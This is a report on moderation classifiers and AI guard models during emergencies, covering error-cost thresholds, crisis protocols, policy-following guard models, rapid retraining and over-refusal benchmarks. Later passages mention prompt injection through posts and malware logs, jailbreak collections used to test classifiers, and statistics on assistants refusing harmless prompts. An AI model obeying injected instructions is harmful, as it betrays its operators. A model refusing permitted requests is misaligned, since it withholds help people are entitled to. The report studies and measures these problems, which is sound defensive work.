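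*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class, because Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and reviews when the estimated probabilities contain errors. In moderation, this means choosing the upper and lower limits of the review band separately, by testing them on labelled items.

The threshold calculated from error costs can differ from the one that works best in practice. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to estimate how likely a language model's moderation decision was to be correct, and sent doubtful decisions to people. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, so with accurate estimates the system should have trusted any decision with at least a 36% chance of being correct. On held-out data, however, the cut-off with the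 lowest cost was consistently near 50%. The gap suggests that the estimates were too optimistic near the cut-off. The researchers avoided this problem by choosing the cut-off with the lowest measured cost.

Some systems don't give probabilities, only a confidence rating from 1 to 10 stated by the model. Hu found that these ratings were better calibrated than internal probabilities for all six general-purpose models. But a ten-point scale is too coarse for thresholds such as 5% or 99.5%. Reasoning guard models whose scores are nearly all zero or one are also too coarse for such thresholds.

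### Milder and reversible actions

A platform can also make errors less damaging by doing something milder than blocking, such as putting a post behind a warning screen, recommending it to fewer people or hiding it until someone checks it. An AI developer can use a fallback. Each of these actions still penalizes harmless items to some extent and prevents only some of the damage from harmful ones.

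Suppose a false block still costs 1 and a missed harm 4. A warning screen costs 0.1 when it covers a harmless post, and reduces the damage from a harmful one from 4 to 1. The expected cost of the screen is then 0.1 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*. Comparing this with the expected costs of allowing and blocking shows that the platform should leave a post alone when *p* is below about 3%, use the screen from 3% to 47%, and block the post from 47%. Without the screen, it should block posts from 20%.

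The screen therefore more than doubles the threshold for blocking, but the platform now interferes in some way with many posts that it would have left alone. Whether this is better for users depends on how mild the action is. For the Al-Shifa hospital video, the Oversight Board approved a warning screen but objected that Meta had also stopped recommending the video to adults. The Board considered this disproportionate for a post that raised awareness of possible war crimes, and said that warning screens and removal from recommendations have separate purposes. Demotion is also hard for users to notice, so few will appeal against it.

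A reversible action does little harm only if someone reverses it in time. Hiding a post for six hours may do almost no harm on a normal day, but if the post tells people which road out of the city is open, the delay may do nearly as much harm as permanent removal. If the cost of temporarily hiding a harmless post rises to 0.8 in the example above, hiding it is not the lowest-cost choice at any score.

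Withholding account strikes also reduces the harm from a false block. Meta did this for some automatic removals in 2023, though the Oversight Board thought this was not enough.

With fallback, a user who is wrongly blocked loses only the difference between the two models' answers. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic also considers signals of how far it can trust an account. These signals change the probability of harm, but not how bad an error would be. The same question about malware may have a 20% chance of being malicious if it comes from an unknown account and a 0.1% chance if it comes from a hospital's security team. The signals help in an emergency only if the hospital's staff have already built up that trust.

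### The dispute over what the errors cost

The arithmetic is uncontroversial once everyone accepts the costs. Most of the disagreement about blocking in emergencies is about the costs themselves.

#### The case for wide blocking

Some missed harms could be bad enough to outweigh an enormous number of false blocks. Anthropic gave this reason for the wide safety margin in Fable 5's biology safeguards, and cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. Attackers with a state's resources know how to disguise their purpose, so a classifier that blocks only obviously dangerous requests will miss the most dangerous attackers.

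Some invented numbers show how strong the argument can be. Suppose that answering one malicious request raises the chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in 100,000. That is ten expected deaths. If one false block in 100,000 leads to a death, the cost rule tells the developer to block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being malicious. The developer should then block a question even if it is 99.99% certain to be harmless.

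Suppose the other numbers stay the same, but during an outbreak one false block in 1,000 leads to a death because doctors and health officials need answers at once. The threshold then rises a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000. Nobody knows any of these quantities to within a factor of ten, and an error of that size in any one of them moves the threshold by a similar factor.

No developer could apply such a low threshold precisely. To check whether a guard model's scores are accurate at one in 10,000, someone would have to label many tens of thousands of requests and recognise the few malicious ones, whose senders are hiding their purpose. For catastrophic risks, a developer therefore has to decide by topic and by user, not by moving a threshold. Anthropic made this kind of choice when it blocked almost all biology at launch.

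Catastrophic costs can justify only so much blocking. The cost of a missed harm, C_MH, is the damage that the answer itself would add. Explaining whether cancer spreads doesn't help an attacker, so C_MH is close to zero for that question, no matter who asks. Blocking such questions widely makes sense only because the classifier can't yet separate them from dangerous ones. A better classifier would remove that reason, but not the reason to block detailed instructions for growing a dangerous virus.

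#### The case against it

False blocks can also lead to deaths, and they do more harm than usual in an emergency. The Oversight Board wrote that restrictions on graphic content can "obstruct information necessary for the safety of people on the ground". It noted that journalists had limited access to Gaza and the internet there was often disrupted, which made posts by ordinary people more valuable. Hugging Face's responders lost help defending their systems while investigating an attack.

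Removing a post can also destroy evidence. Meta told the Board that it keeps rule-violating content for one year. War crimes investigations often take much longer, and the Board asked Meta to preserve such material for longer and make it more accessible. Anyone who estimates the harm of a removal in the week it happens can easily overlook the lost evidence, because nobody yet knows which video a court will need.

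The Board accepted that a company may temporarily give more weight to safety at the start of a crisis. But it distinguished the days after October 7, when attackers were using social media to broadcast their atrocities, from November, when people were documenting the harm to civilians in Gaza. By then, a missed harm did less damage than before and a false block did more. Under the cost rule, both changes call for a higher threshold, but Meta kept the lower one into December.

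#### Who bears the errors

The cost rule adds up costs regardless of who bears them, so ten thousand false blocks have the same total whether they are spread over a whole country or fall mostly on one community. The human rights standards that the Board applies don't allow this, because they prohibit discrimination and require a restriction to be the least intrusive one that achieves its purpose. Human Rights Watch describes the suppression of posts supporting Palestinians as systemic. A group that loses many posts at once may lose its ability to report what is happening to it.

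The base-rate correction sharpens this conflict. Suppose hateful comments are more common in one region than in another, and the platform requires 80% certainty in both. To apply that standard, it has to use a lower threshold on the original scores where hate is more common. A harmless comment that scores 30% may then disappear in one region and stay visible in the other, only because of what the writer's neighbours have posted. Meta could have defended its lower threshold for Palestinians as an equal standard of certainty, but its employees could reasonably object that it treated people who had written the same harmless words unequally.

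No formula can satisfy both ideas of fairness when base rates differ. But the objection is much stronger if the classifier is also less accurate for the group with the lower threshold, as it probably was for Palestinian Arabic, because the platform then can't show that it is applying the same standard of certainty.

For most platform posts, wide blocking seems harder to justify after the first few days, because one post can usually do only limited damage and people quickly learn what they need to share. Wide blocking is easiest to justify for a narrow group of requests to AI assistants, where an answer could substantially help someone carry out a mass killing. It is hard to justify for ordinary health questions, which increase the most during an outbreak.

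### Who sets the costs

In practice, the company that runs the classifier sets the costs, and it may count mainly its own. Bachar and colleagues, many of whom work for the moderation company Zefr, calculated the cost of a review from reviewers' time and hourly pay. They estimated the cost of an error from the revenue the business would lose when dissatisfied customers left. This method is sensible for a commercial service, but it gives no weight to a resident who misses an evacuation notice unless the company eventually loses a customer as a result. It also uses one cost for all errors, so it can't weight a missed threat differently from a wrongly hidden joke.

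The costs assigned to errors can also change when management changes its mind. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would require much higher confidence before its filters removed content. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid* quotes him acknowledging a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but remove fewer innocent people's posts. He justified the change by citing the filters' mistakes and did not claim that users had become less hostile, so the new threshold reflected a different weighing of the errors.

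Companies seldom state how much worse they consider a missed harm than a false block, but someone with access to the decisions can estimate the ratio their threshold implies by labeling a sample of items that scored just above it. A sample of all blocked items would include many obvious violations and so understate how often borderline blocks are wrong. If 2 of 50 borderline items turn out to be harmful, the company is blocking 24 harmless items for each harmful one at the margin, which is reasonable only if it considers a missed harm at least 24 times as bad as a false block. Even this rough estimate gives the person responsible for the threshold a specific ratio to justify. With so few labels, however, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 6 to 200, so a firm conclusion needs a larger sample.

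## Changing the system while the emergency lasts

An operator can change a threshold within minutes, but a threshold can't separate items that have the same score. If a classifier gives a new slur and a friendly greeting the same score, somebody has to change what the system recognises or which rule it applies. The table lists the main ways to do this, from fastest to slowest. The times are approximate and start when somebody has found the problem.

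| Change | Time | What it can fix | What it can break | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list or exception | Minutes | A new slur, or a name that wrongly triggers blocks | Harmless uses of the word; an exception can shelter abuse | Successful appeals cluster on one word, or abusive posts start to contain the exempt phrase |
| Bank of known items | Minutes | Copies of a known video, image or text | News reports and appeals for help that reuse the item | Edited copies stay up, and journalists appeal |
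| Policy text that a guard model reads | Hours, with a check | A changed rule | Neighbouring rules and exceptions | Verdicts stay the same where they should change, or change where they shouldn't |
| Fresh examples or user reports, without retraining | About a day | Kinds of content that people have just judged | Similar-looking content, especially if the reports were false | Errors spread from one reported case to its neighbours |
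| Retraining | 16 hours to two months | A whole new kind of attack or harm | Older skills | Scores fall on older test sets |

### Word lists and banks of known items

A blocklist needs no training data, so an operator can add a new slur within the hour. But the word may also have harmless uses, as Meta learned after a contractor's employee copied "#AlAqsa" into its list of hidden hashtags. Before an entry goes live, the operator can search the last day's posts for it and ask someone who speaks the language to read 50 of the matches. If the word occurs in 4,000 posts a day and 45 of the 50 are abusive, blocking it would remove about 400 harmless posts a day, many of them probably from people quoting the abuse to object to it. If reviewers can handle 4,000 extra posts a day, sending them all to review instead avoids most of these errors.

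Exceptions can also let harmful posts through. If an operator exempts every post that names a bombed hospital, people can get threats against its patients past the system by naming the hospital. A safer exception turns off one specific trigger and leaves all other rules in force, so the system can still remove those threats.

A matching bank stores a digital fingerprint of each known item and compares new posts with it. The fingerprint identifies the item but not the reason for posting it, which is why Meta's bank removed hostage videos that people had shared to help the hostages. Each entry therefore needs its own action (remove, warn or review), a written reason and a review date. When the reason no longer applies, the operator can find every post that the entry removed and restore it. Meta instead applied its exception for hostage videos only to new posts.

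### Rewriting the policy that a guard model reads

An ordinary classifier learns where a policy's boundary lies only from thousands of labelled examples, so a new rule requires new labels and new training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a guard model that instead takes the operator's written policy as input along with each item to check. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. If the operator edits the policy, the new rule applies to the next item.

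OpenAI released the model in two sizes that anyone can download. It had already used the method internally in the safety reasoner that now checks Astra's answers. The company often starts a launch with a strict policy and adjusts it as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than the model.

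A policy edit also can't help with content that never reaches the safety reasoner. The small classifier in front of it may not pass on a post that contains a new slur, so the operator may have to loosen that classifier as well.

#### Do these models follow the new text?

Models follow simple rules fairly well and exceptions much less reliably. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations, each with three versions of a policy, and asked them exactly which rules each conversation broke. The simplest version had about 16 independent rules. The second had about 29 rules and added exceptions and conditions. The third expressed similar rules through invented concepts that no model could have met in training. The table shows how often each model named exactly the right set of rules.

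| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The test is strict because one wrong rule out of 16 makes the whole answer wrong. If errors on different rules were independent, a score of 38.6% would mean that the model judged about 94% of individual rules correctly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a similarly strict test, in which the larger model got every policy right for 46.3% of items.

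The jump from 2.0% to 42.3% is the most useful result for an operator. The model could apply many of the exceptions when it checked one rule at a time with the relevant context beside it, but missed them in a long policy. An operator should therefore put an emergency exception directly under the rule it changes and, where time allows, ask about each rule separately. Checking 29 rules separately takes 29 calls to the model instead of one.

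Zhang and colleagues also identified common mistakes. Even GPT-5.5 sometimes attributed a claim to the speaker when the speaker had denied it or attributed it to someone else. Models also applied exceptions because a single phrase seemed to fit, and overlooked context that ruled them out. For example, an exception for news reporting could protect a propagandist who starts a post with "breaking news".

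Some guard models don't use the policy an operator gives them. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave new rules as text to Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories of harm. Qwen3Guard caught only about 2% of violations on DynaBench, a public test, partly because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, DynaBench includes rules such as "Never use emojis", which a harm classifier has no reason to enforce. But Qwen3Guard still caught only about 27% on Feng and colleagues' own test, which covers the actions of AI agents. The larger AdaGuard model, trained on cases where the same action is allowed under one policy and forbidden under another, caught 82% on that test and 75% on DynaBench.

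Image guards have the same difficulty, which matters when a platform decides to allow war photographs that it would normally remove. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models change their verdict when the policy changes but the picture doesn't. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 45.5. The paper's own small model, trained on matched pairs of policies, scored 72.1.

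Adding detail to the policy doesn't necessarily change decisions either. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two models made the same decision at every level of detail on 95% and 96% of random posts. But most random posts probably break no rule under any wording, and the disputed posts that the extra detail is written for are too rare to affect these figures much.

After editing the policy, the operator should run the model on two small sets of recent posts, one whose verdicts should change and one of similar posts whose verdicts should stay the same. Reading the model's reasoning helps to locate a misunderstanding, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning can misstate the policy. Posts may also contain instructions aimed at the model. In one test of such tricks in ordinary chat, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%.

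### Learning from fresh examples without retraining

Some rules are easier to convey through examples than to write down. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that decides each post by comparing it with earlier decisions. A model first condenses the post into a short summary that keeps its most suspicious phrases. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 and applies the most common label among those that are similar enough. If none are, a person decides, so the system doesn't make confident guesses about unfamiliar posts.

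The operator changes the policy by relabeling cases. Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, 10,000 of which got a different label under a revised policy. After the revision, the system's average precision fell from 84.6% to 82.9%, while a conventionally trained model's fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. The conventional model apparently kept what it had learned from the old labels, so the comparison mainly shows that having current labels helps.

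If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 cases in the library needed a new label. Relabelling them at one minute each would take 20 moderators almost seven hours. Voting could also go wrong in an emergency if the operator stores hundreds of near-copies of one viral post. If a labelling mistake is repeated across those copies, they can outvote every other case. The operator needs only one copy of each post.

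#### Turning user reports into rules

*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses corrections from users instead of staff labels, and leaves the guard model unchanged. At the end of each day, a larger model reads the reported mistakes and writes up to three general rules, such as one that allows even people in confidential jobs to share public information. The next day, the system retrieves relevant rules and adds them to the guard model's instructions. Where similar cases have received opposite labels, the system also writes narrower rules that describe the difference.

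A general rule takes effect only after it has gathered enough evidence. If *s* reports support the rule and *c* contradict it, the system calculates

confidence = the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution.

This is a cautious estimate of how often the rule is right, and it must reach 0.55. With no contradictions, it equals 0.05^(1/(s + 1)), where s is the number of supporting reports. That gives 0.22 after one report, just under 0.55 after four and 0.61 after five. A rule with one contradiction needs about seven supporting reports.

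In simulations of five to ten days, this raised the guard model's average F1 from 0.82 to 0.96. F1 was 0.93 when Kim and colleagues made 10% of the reports wrong, and 0.92 when they made 20% wrong. With 20% wrong and no evidence requirement, it fell to 0.85. The tests used English-language benchmarks about privacy and harmful agents, and involved no real users.

#### When the reports are hostile or mistaken

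A coordinated campaign of false reports is harder to withstand than random mistakes. Five people who agree to report the same thing can supply five uncontradicted reports in an afternoon. LiSA makes this worse because it starts each new rule with credit for every report that day that makes the same kind of correction, whatever its subject. If seven of a day's eight reports are of wrongful blocks, any new "allow" rule starts with seven supporting reports and one against. That is enough for the rule to take effect, even if only one of the seven concerned its subject. LiSA sets no evidence requirement for the narrower rules, so one false report that resembles a genuine one can create a rule.

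Honest reports are also one-sided. People complain when an assistant refuses them, but someone who gets help with an attack has no reason to report it, so an assistant that learns from its users will get reports mostly about false blocks. On a platform, reports usually push toward more blocking, because users can report any post they dislike. In LiSA's simulations, the system received a report of every mistake, whether it had wrongly blocked something or wrongly allowed it.

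An operator can reduce these risks by counting people instead of reports and treating a burst of near-identical reports as one. Someone who knows the language and the rule should then confirm a sample of the reports before a new rule affects other users. LiSA can require more evidence for "allow" rules than for "refuse" rules, but Kim and colleagues did not show how well this controls the balance between wrongly allowing and wrongly refusing requests.

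### Retraining within a day

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that the Chinese security company Sangfor has updated this way since April 2026. The model is small (1.7 billion parameters) and checks requests and answers for business customers.

1. Staff confirm that the model has a new weakness and collect at least 30 examples. This takes about two hours. Customers report some weaknesses, and software also looks for clusters of requests unlike anything in the training data.
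2. Language models write about 4,000 new training examples, half harmful and half harmless, in about five hours.
3. Other checks remove bad labels and select the most useful examples, in about three hours.
4. The system retrains the model from its original base on all the examples kept so far, in about six hours.
5. The new version goes live if it scores at least 95 on the new threat (F1, out of 100) and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If not, the system tries a corrective round of training or writes new examples.

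The whole cycle took 16 hours, or 24 with the corrective round, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. These included requests disguised in classical Chinese, false claims about territory, and requests for help with gambling.

The updates reduced both missed harmful requests and wrongly flagged harmless ones. The original model missed 57% of harmful gambling requests, and the updated one missed about 1%. On role-play requests, the original mainly over-blocked. It flagged 67% of the harmless ones, and the update cut this to under 2%.

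The model also kept most of its older skills. The table shows its F1 on six public tests before the updates, at its lowest point during them, and after the sixth update.

| Public test | Original | Lowest after any update | After six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 86.3 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 86.6 |
| XSTest | 79.7 | 80.9 | 82.7 |
| OpenAI moderation | 77.0 | 73.8 | 76.8 |
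| CHi-S | 88.5 | 88.5 | 91.6 |
| S-Eval | 93.7 | 91.1 | 94.7 |

Five scores ended slightly higher and one slightly lower, but the middle column also matters because an intermediate version is in use during an emergency. The gambling update lowered the score on OpenAI's moderation test by four points, and a later update recovered most of them. The release rule would not have stopped that version, because it compares scores on earlier new threats and not on the public tests. The corrective round for role-play also lowered the model's score from 73.2 to 68.7 on an attack it had not yet learned, which disguises requests as mathematics.

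Ming and colleagues also found that training a model only on its mistakes can make it flag more harmless requests. On gambling, most of the difficult examples were harmful requests that the model had missed. After training on the difficult examples alone, the model flagged 8.8% of harmless gambling requests, compared with 1.5% when the training set also included easy examples, most of them harmless. An operator who retrains on a week of missed propaganda without adding ordinary posts about the war should expect a similar rise in false blocks.

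These results come from the company's own product, and the 16 hours don't include the time before somebody noticed the threat. The one failure was an attack in a language with little training data. The language models that write the examples are weak in such languages, so the method is least reliable in places where it may be most needed during a local emergency. The method also handles only single requests or exchanges, not long conversations. Sangfor keeps a person at the start of each update to make it hard for attackers to poison the training data.

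Not every retraining project is as fast as Sangfor's. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules of Fable 5's biology classifier, partly because the company also had to test the new version against deliberate attempts to evade it.

### Access for people who need the blocked help

None of these changes identifies the user to a guard model. AI companies now run programmes that verify people like Hugging Face's responders in advance. According to Liu, in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted through its Cyber Verification Program or its Life Sciences Verification Program. The cyber programme resembles OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, in which Liu had also enrolled.

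Biologists have fewer ways to get access to looser safeguards. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the life-sciences programme as invite-only. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can considerably hinder beneficial research. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers a team plan to verified heads of academic and nonprofit laboratories, but permission to use the looser safeguards is separate.

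An institution that has to sign a contract and then pass a biosafety review is unlikely to finish over a weekend, which is how long the intruder moved through Hugging Face's systems. It might finish during a seven-week outbreak, but it would not have approval in the early days. Hospitals, public health laboratories and security teams therefore need to apply before an emergency. They should also check that the approval covers night staff and the software they will use.

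Providers could shorten the wait by agreeing in advance with national health agencies and computer emergency teams on whom to admit. An agency could then vouch for a laboratory within hours, and the provider could grant it access for two weeks and monitor its use closely. An attacker could still take over a trusted account, so the looser safeguards should cover only the work the emergency requires.

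#### A local model as backup

An open-weight model on an organisation's own machines, like the one Hugging Face's team used, keeps working if a commercial provider blocks the request, suspends the account or goes offline. But the best open models are some months behind the best commercial ones, and a team that first has to find, download and test an open model loses time it may need for the emergency.

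A usable backup means that the team has already:

- chosen a model, checked its licence and stored a verified copy
- reserved hardware that can run it on files as large as a real incident log
- tried it on an old incident and recorded where it made mistakes
- isolated it from the internet and from the systems under attack
- decided who may use it and where the record of their requests goes.

Isolation matters because a malware log can contain text written to give the model instructions. The access rules matter because no provider monitors a local model for misuse. An organisation can check requests itself by running a guard model such as gpt-oss-safeguard alongside the local model, with a policy written for its own staff.

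### Who may declare an emergency, and for how long

Meta has had a written procedure for these decisions, the Crisis Policy Protocol, since August 2022. The Oversight Board called for one in 2021, after reviewing Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook. The protocol sets out when Meta treats an event as a crisis and which temporary measures it can then use.

Meta was slow to use the protocol during the 2024 riots in Britain. On July 29, an attacker killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, and false rumours spread that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker. Riots began the next day and continued until August 7, but Meta didn't activate the protocol until August 6. In April 2025, the Oversight Board ruled that Meta should have removed three Facebook posts from that period that it had left up, including one that called for people to smash mosques.

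The Board traced part of the delay to how the protocol starts. Meta's listed conditions might or might not lead to activation, so somebody still had to decide whether they were serious enough. The Board recommended a core set of conditions that would be enough to activate the protocol immediately. Automatic triggers will sometimes declare an emergency that turns out to be minor. This does little harm if activation only brings in extra reviewers and monitoring, but much more if it also lowers thresholds. A company can therefore bring in the reviewers and monitoring automatically and leave decisions about blocking to people.

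Activation alone doesn't ensure that anyone looks at the right posts, as the fake video of Haifa showed in 2025. It also doesn't ensure that the measures end. The thresholds Meta lowered in October 2023 were still in place two months later, and its pandemic rule for closing user reports lasted more than three years.

The EU's Digital Services Act limits how long crisis requirements on platforms can last. Article 36 defines a crisis as an extraordinary event that seriously threatens public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The European Commission can then require very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess whether their services contribute to the threat and to take proportionate measures. It can do this only if a board of national regulators recommends it. The platform chooses the specific measures.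 The requirement can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more.

Under Article 48 of the same law, the Commission can invite platforms to draw up and test voluntary crisis protocols. The protocols must state when the measures start, how long they last and how they protect fundamental rights. Participants must also report publicly once the measures end.

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, proposed similar duties in June 2025, partly in response to the riots. Certain services would have to keep an internal crisis protocol and review their performance after each crisis, and large ones would need a dedicated channel for the police. The consultation closed in October 2025, and Ofcom planned to publish its final decisions in 2026. The proposals are not binding until Ofcom adopts them and the revised codes of practice pass through Parliament.

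### A one-page procedure

The following procedure combines these lessons for a company that runs a classifier or guard model. The deadlines are suggestions, and a small team can combine roles as long as no one approves their own change.

| Step | Who decides | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 hour of a serious alarm: open an incident | The duty manager, alone if necessary | The time, the evidence, and the countries, languages and topics affected |
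| Within 3 hours: label 50 blocked and 50 allowed items | A speaker of the language and a policy specialist | The items, the labels and any disagreements |
| Choose the narrowest change that fixes the error | The policy owner for rules and thresholds, the engineering lead for models | The old and new settings, the reason, the errors expected to rise and fall, and the expiry time |
| Try the change on the last day's traffic | A second engineer, after a language reviewer has read a sample of the changed decisions | How many decisions changed, and how many of the sampled changes were right |
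| Release it and watch both kinds of error | The duty manager, who can undo it at any time without approval | Hourly blocks, successful appeals, user reports and model versions |
| Before it expires: end it or renew it | A senior manager who did not approve the original change | Fresh labels, the reason for renewal and the new expiry time |
| When it ends: repair the damage | The head of appeals | Posts restored, strikes cancelled and users notified |

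Emergency thresholds, blocklist entries and exceptions expire after 72 hours. A temporary change to the written policy expires after 14 days. Whoever renews any of them needs a new sample of labels, because the evidence from the first day may no longer apply. After 90 days, the company must either drop the change or adopt it as a normal rule, through its usual process and with a public announcement. A retrained model has no expiry date, so the company keeps the previous version ready and decides after 14 days which one to use.

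The software has to enforce these dates, since people busy with an emergency forget them. It warns the duty manager 12 hours before a change expires and restores the previous setting if nobody renews it. For a few measures, such as hiding the locations of shelters, people could die if the measure lapsed. The company lists these in advance, and the software keeps calling managers until one of them decides whether to renew the measure.

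## Testing before an emergency and auditing after it

Expiry dates limit how long a bad emergency setting can last, but they don't help an operator predict whether the classifier will work properly in the next emergency or count its errors afterward. Both tasks require different tests from the ones developers usually run before release.

### Why random test sets flatter a classifier

Developers usually shuffle a collection of labelled posts, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. Suppose 80% are used for training, and the collection contains 40 posts that repeat one false rumour about a burst dam. About 32 of those posts will land in the training set and eight in the test set. The classifier can get those eight right by recognising the rumour, but that won't help it classify new rumours when another dam bursts.

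In *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, Mu, Song and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on posts from Twitter and the Chinese platform Weibo. They compared a shuffled split with a split by time, which uses the oldest 70% of posts for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 20% for testing. The table shows the share of test posts that two of the models labelled correctly. BERT uses only the post, while Bi-GCN also uses the network of replies.

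| Collection and model | Shuffled | Split by time |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15, Bi-GCN | 83.8% | 41.5% |
| Twitter 16, Bi-GCN | 85.4% | 48.9% |
| Weibo 20, BERT | 92.0% | 73.8% |
| Weibo 16, BERT | 91.8% | 88.9% |

The Twitter collections have four labels, so random guessing would get about a quarter right. On Weibo 16, a model that also used the comments did best and lost less than one percentage point under the time split. Comments on false rumours often contained words such as "false" and "truth", which may have revealed the label. Few people have commented in the first minutes of an emergency, so a fair test should include only the comments that existed when the platform had to decide.

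Slower changes, over several years, can also make classifiers perform worse. Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, trained classifiers on one year of data and tested them on every other year. They kept the mix of labels constant, so a base-rate shift could not explain the results. On tweets about gender equality, the best language model lost more than 10% of its performance on tweets from five years later. On Amazon book reviews, performance on later years stayed stable, probably because reviewers' vocabulary changes little. The choice of classification algorithm hardly affected the size of the loss.

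Alkhalifa and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that can be computed without labels. They divided the number of words shared by the training and test years by the number found only in the test year. This ratio's correlation with performance was between 0.49 and 0.58, which is strong enough to suggest which classifiers to retest first but too weak to replace the test. Comparing whole years can also miss a sudden break like the one Justen and colleagues found in March 2020.

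### Holding out a whole event

A time split can still put the beginning of an emergency into the training data. If a war starts in October and the test period starts in December, the classifier has already trained on two months of the war. To see how it would handle a new war, the tester has to remove every post about this one from the training data and test the classifier on those posts. With ten past events, this means training the classifier ten times, each time leaving out a different one.

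Rumour researchers have used this method since at least 2015, but Mu and colleagues could not use it because their collections don't record which posts are about the same event. An operator can avoid this problem by having reviewers tag the event whenever they label a post.

Most tests of guard models still take their training and test prompts from the same collections, but a few recent studies hold out whole collections for testing. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on 18 collections of attacks and harmless prompts. One classifier's AUROC was 0.996 with shuffled data but 0.912 on collections left out of its training. Across four underlying language models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

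Part of the explanation may be that eleven of the collections are entirely harmful or entirely harmless. A classifier can do well on these by recognising where a prompt comes from, such as by learning that office emails are safe. A separate model could identify a prompt's collection with up to 96.6% accuracy. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap. The test can overestimate a classifier's performance if the collections resemble each other, and it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the classifier.

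Majhi and colleagues trained guard classifiers on four collections of jailbreaks and tested them on five others. LightGBM, a simple classifier based on word counts, caught 26% of the jailbreaks, compared with 96% in a shuffled test. Gemma-2-2B, a fine-tuned language model, caught 67%, compared with 97%. Only Mamba-130M, a small neural network, still caught about 97%.

Mamba's result is less impressive than it looks. Only 100 of the 3,296 test prompts were harmless, and a test with so few can easily hide over-blocking. The published figures imply that Mamba wrongly flagged about 40 of those 100. Mamba was also trained on disguised prompts that the researchers made from a mix of all nine collections, so its training data may have included altered versions of the test prompts.

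A classifier can also do worse on a new collection for reasons other than new content. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a comparison of hate-speech classifiers, notes that its collections differ in definitions, text sources and annotators at once. An operator can avoid most of this confusion by testing on an event held out from its own data and labeled by the same team under the same rules.

### Test sets for over-refusal

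Developers also test AI assistants with fixed sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 such prompts, written by hand, with 25 for each of ten types, such as figures of speech and questions about video games. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts, because an assistant that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and another 22% in part.

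*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the process. A language model with few restrictions wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each one into five that should be harmless. Three other models then voted on which rewrites were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,300 that several leading models had refused.

Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are harmful. Across 80,000 prompts, that would be up to about 1,400, more than the number in the hard subset. These mistakes are probably more common in that subset because its prompts were chosen for being refused by models, so some refusals there may be correct.

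Old test sets also become too easy. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) ran ten public test sets on six models in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, but between 15% and 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer set. According to *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), FalseReject's test portion has 1,187 human-labelled prompts in 46 categories.

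Jordan also counted blocks by the provider's guard model separately from refusals that the assistant wrote. Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, and Anthropic's classifier stopped another 17.4% before the model finished answering. A tester who reads only completed answers would miss most of the blocks. Searching for stock phrases to detect refusals overstated GPT-5 mini's refusal rate across all the test sets (33% instead of 21%) and understated Opus 5's (7% instead of 11.5%).

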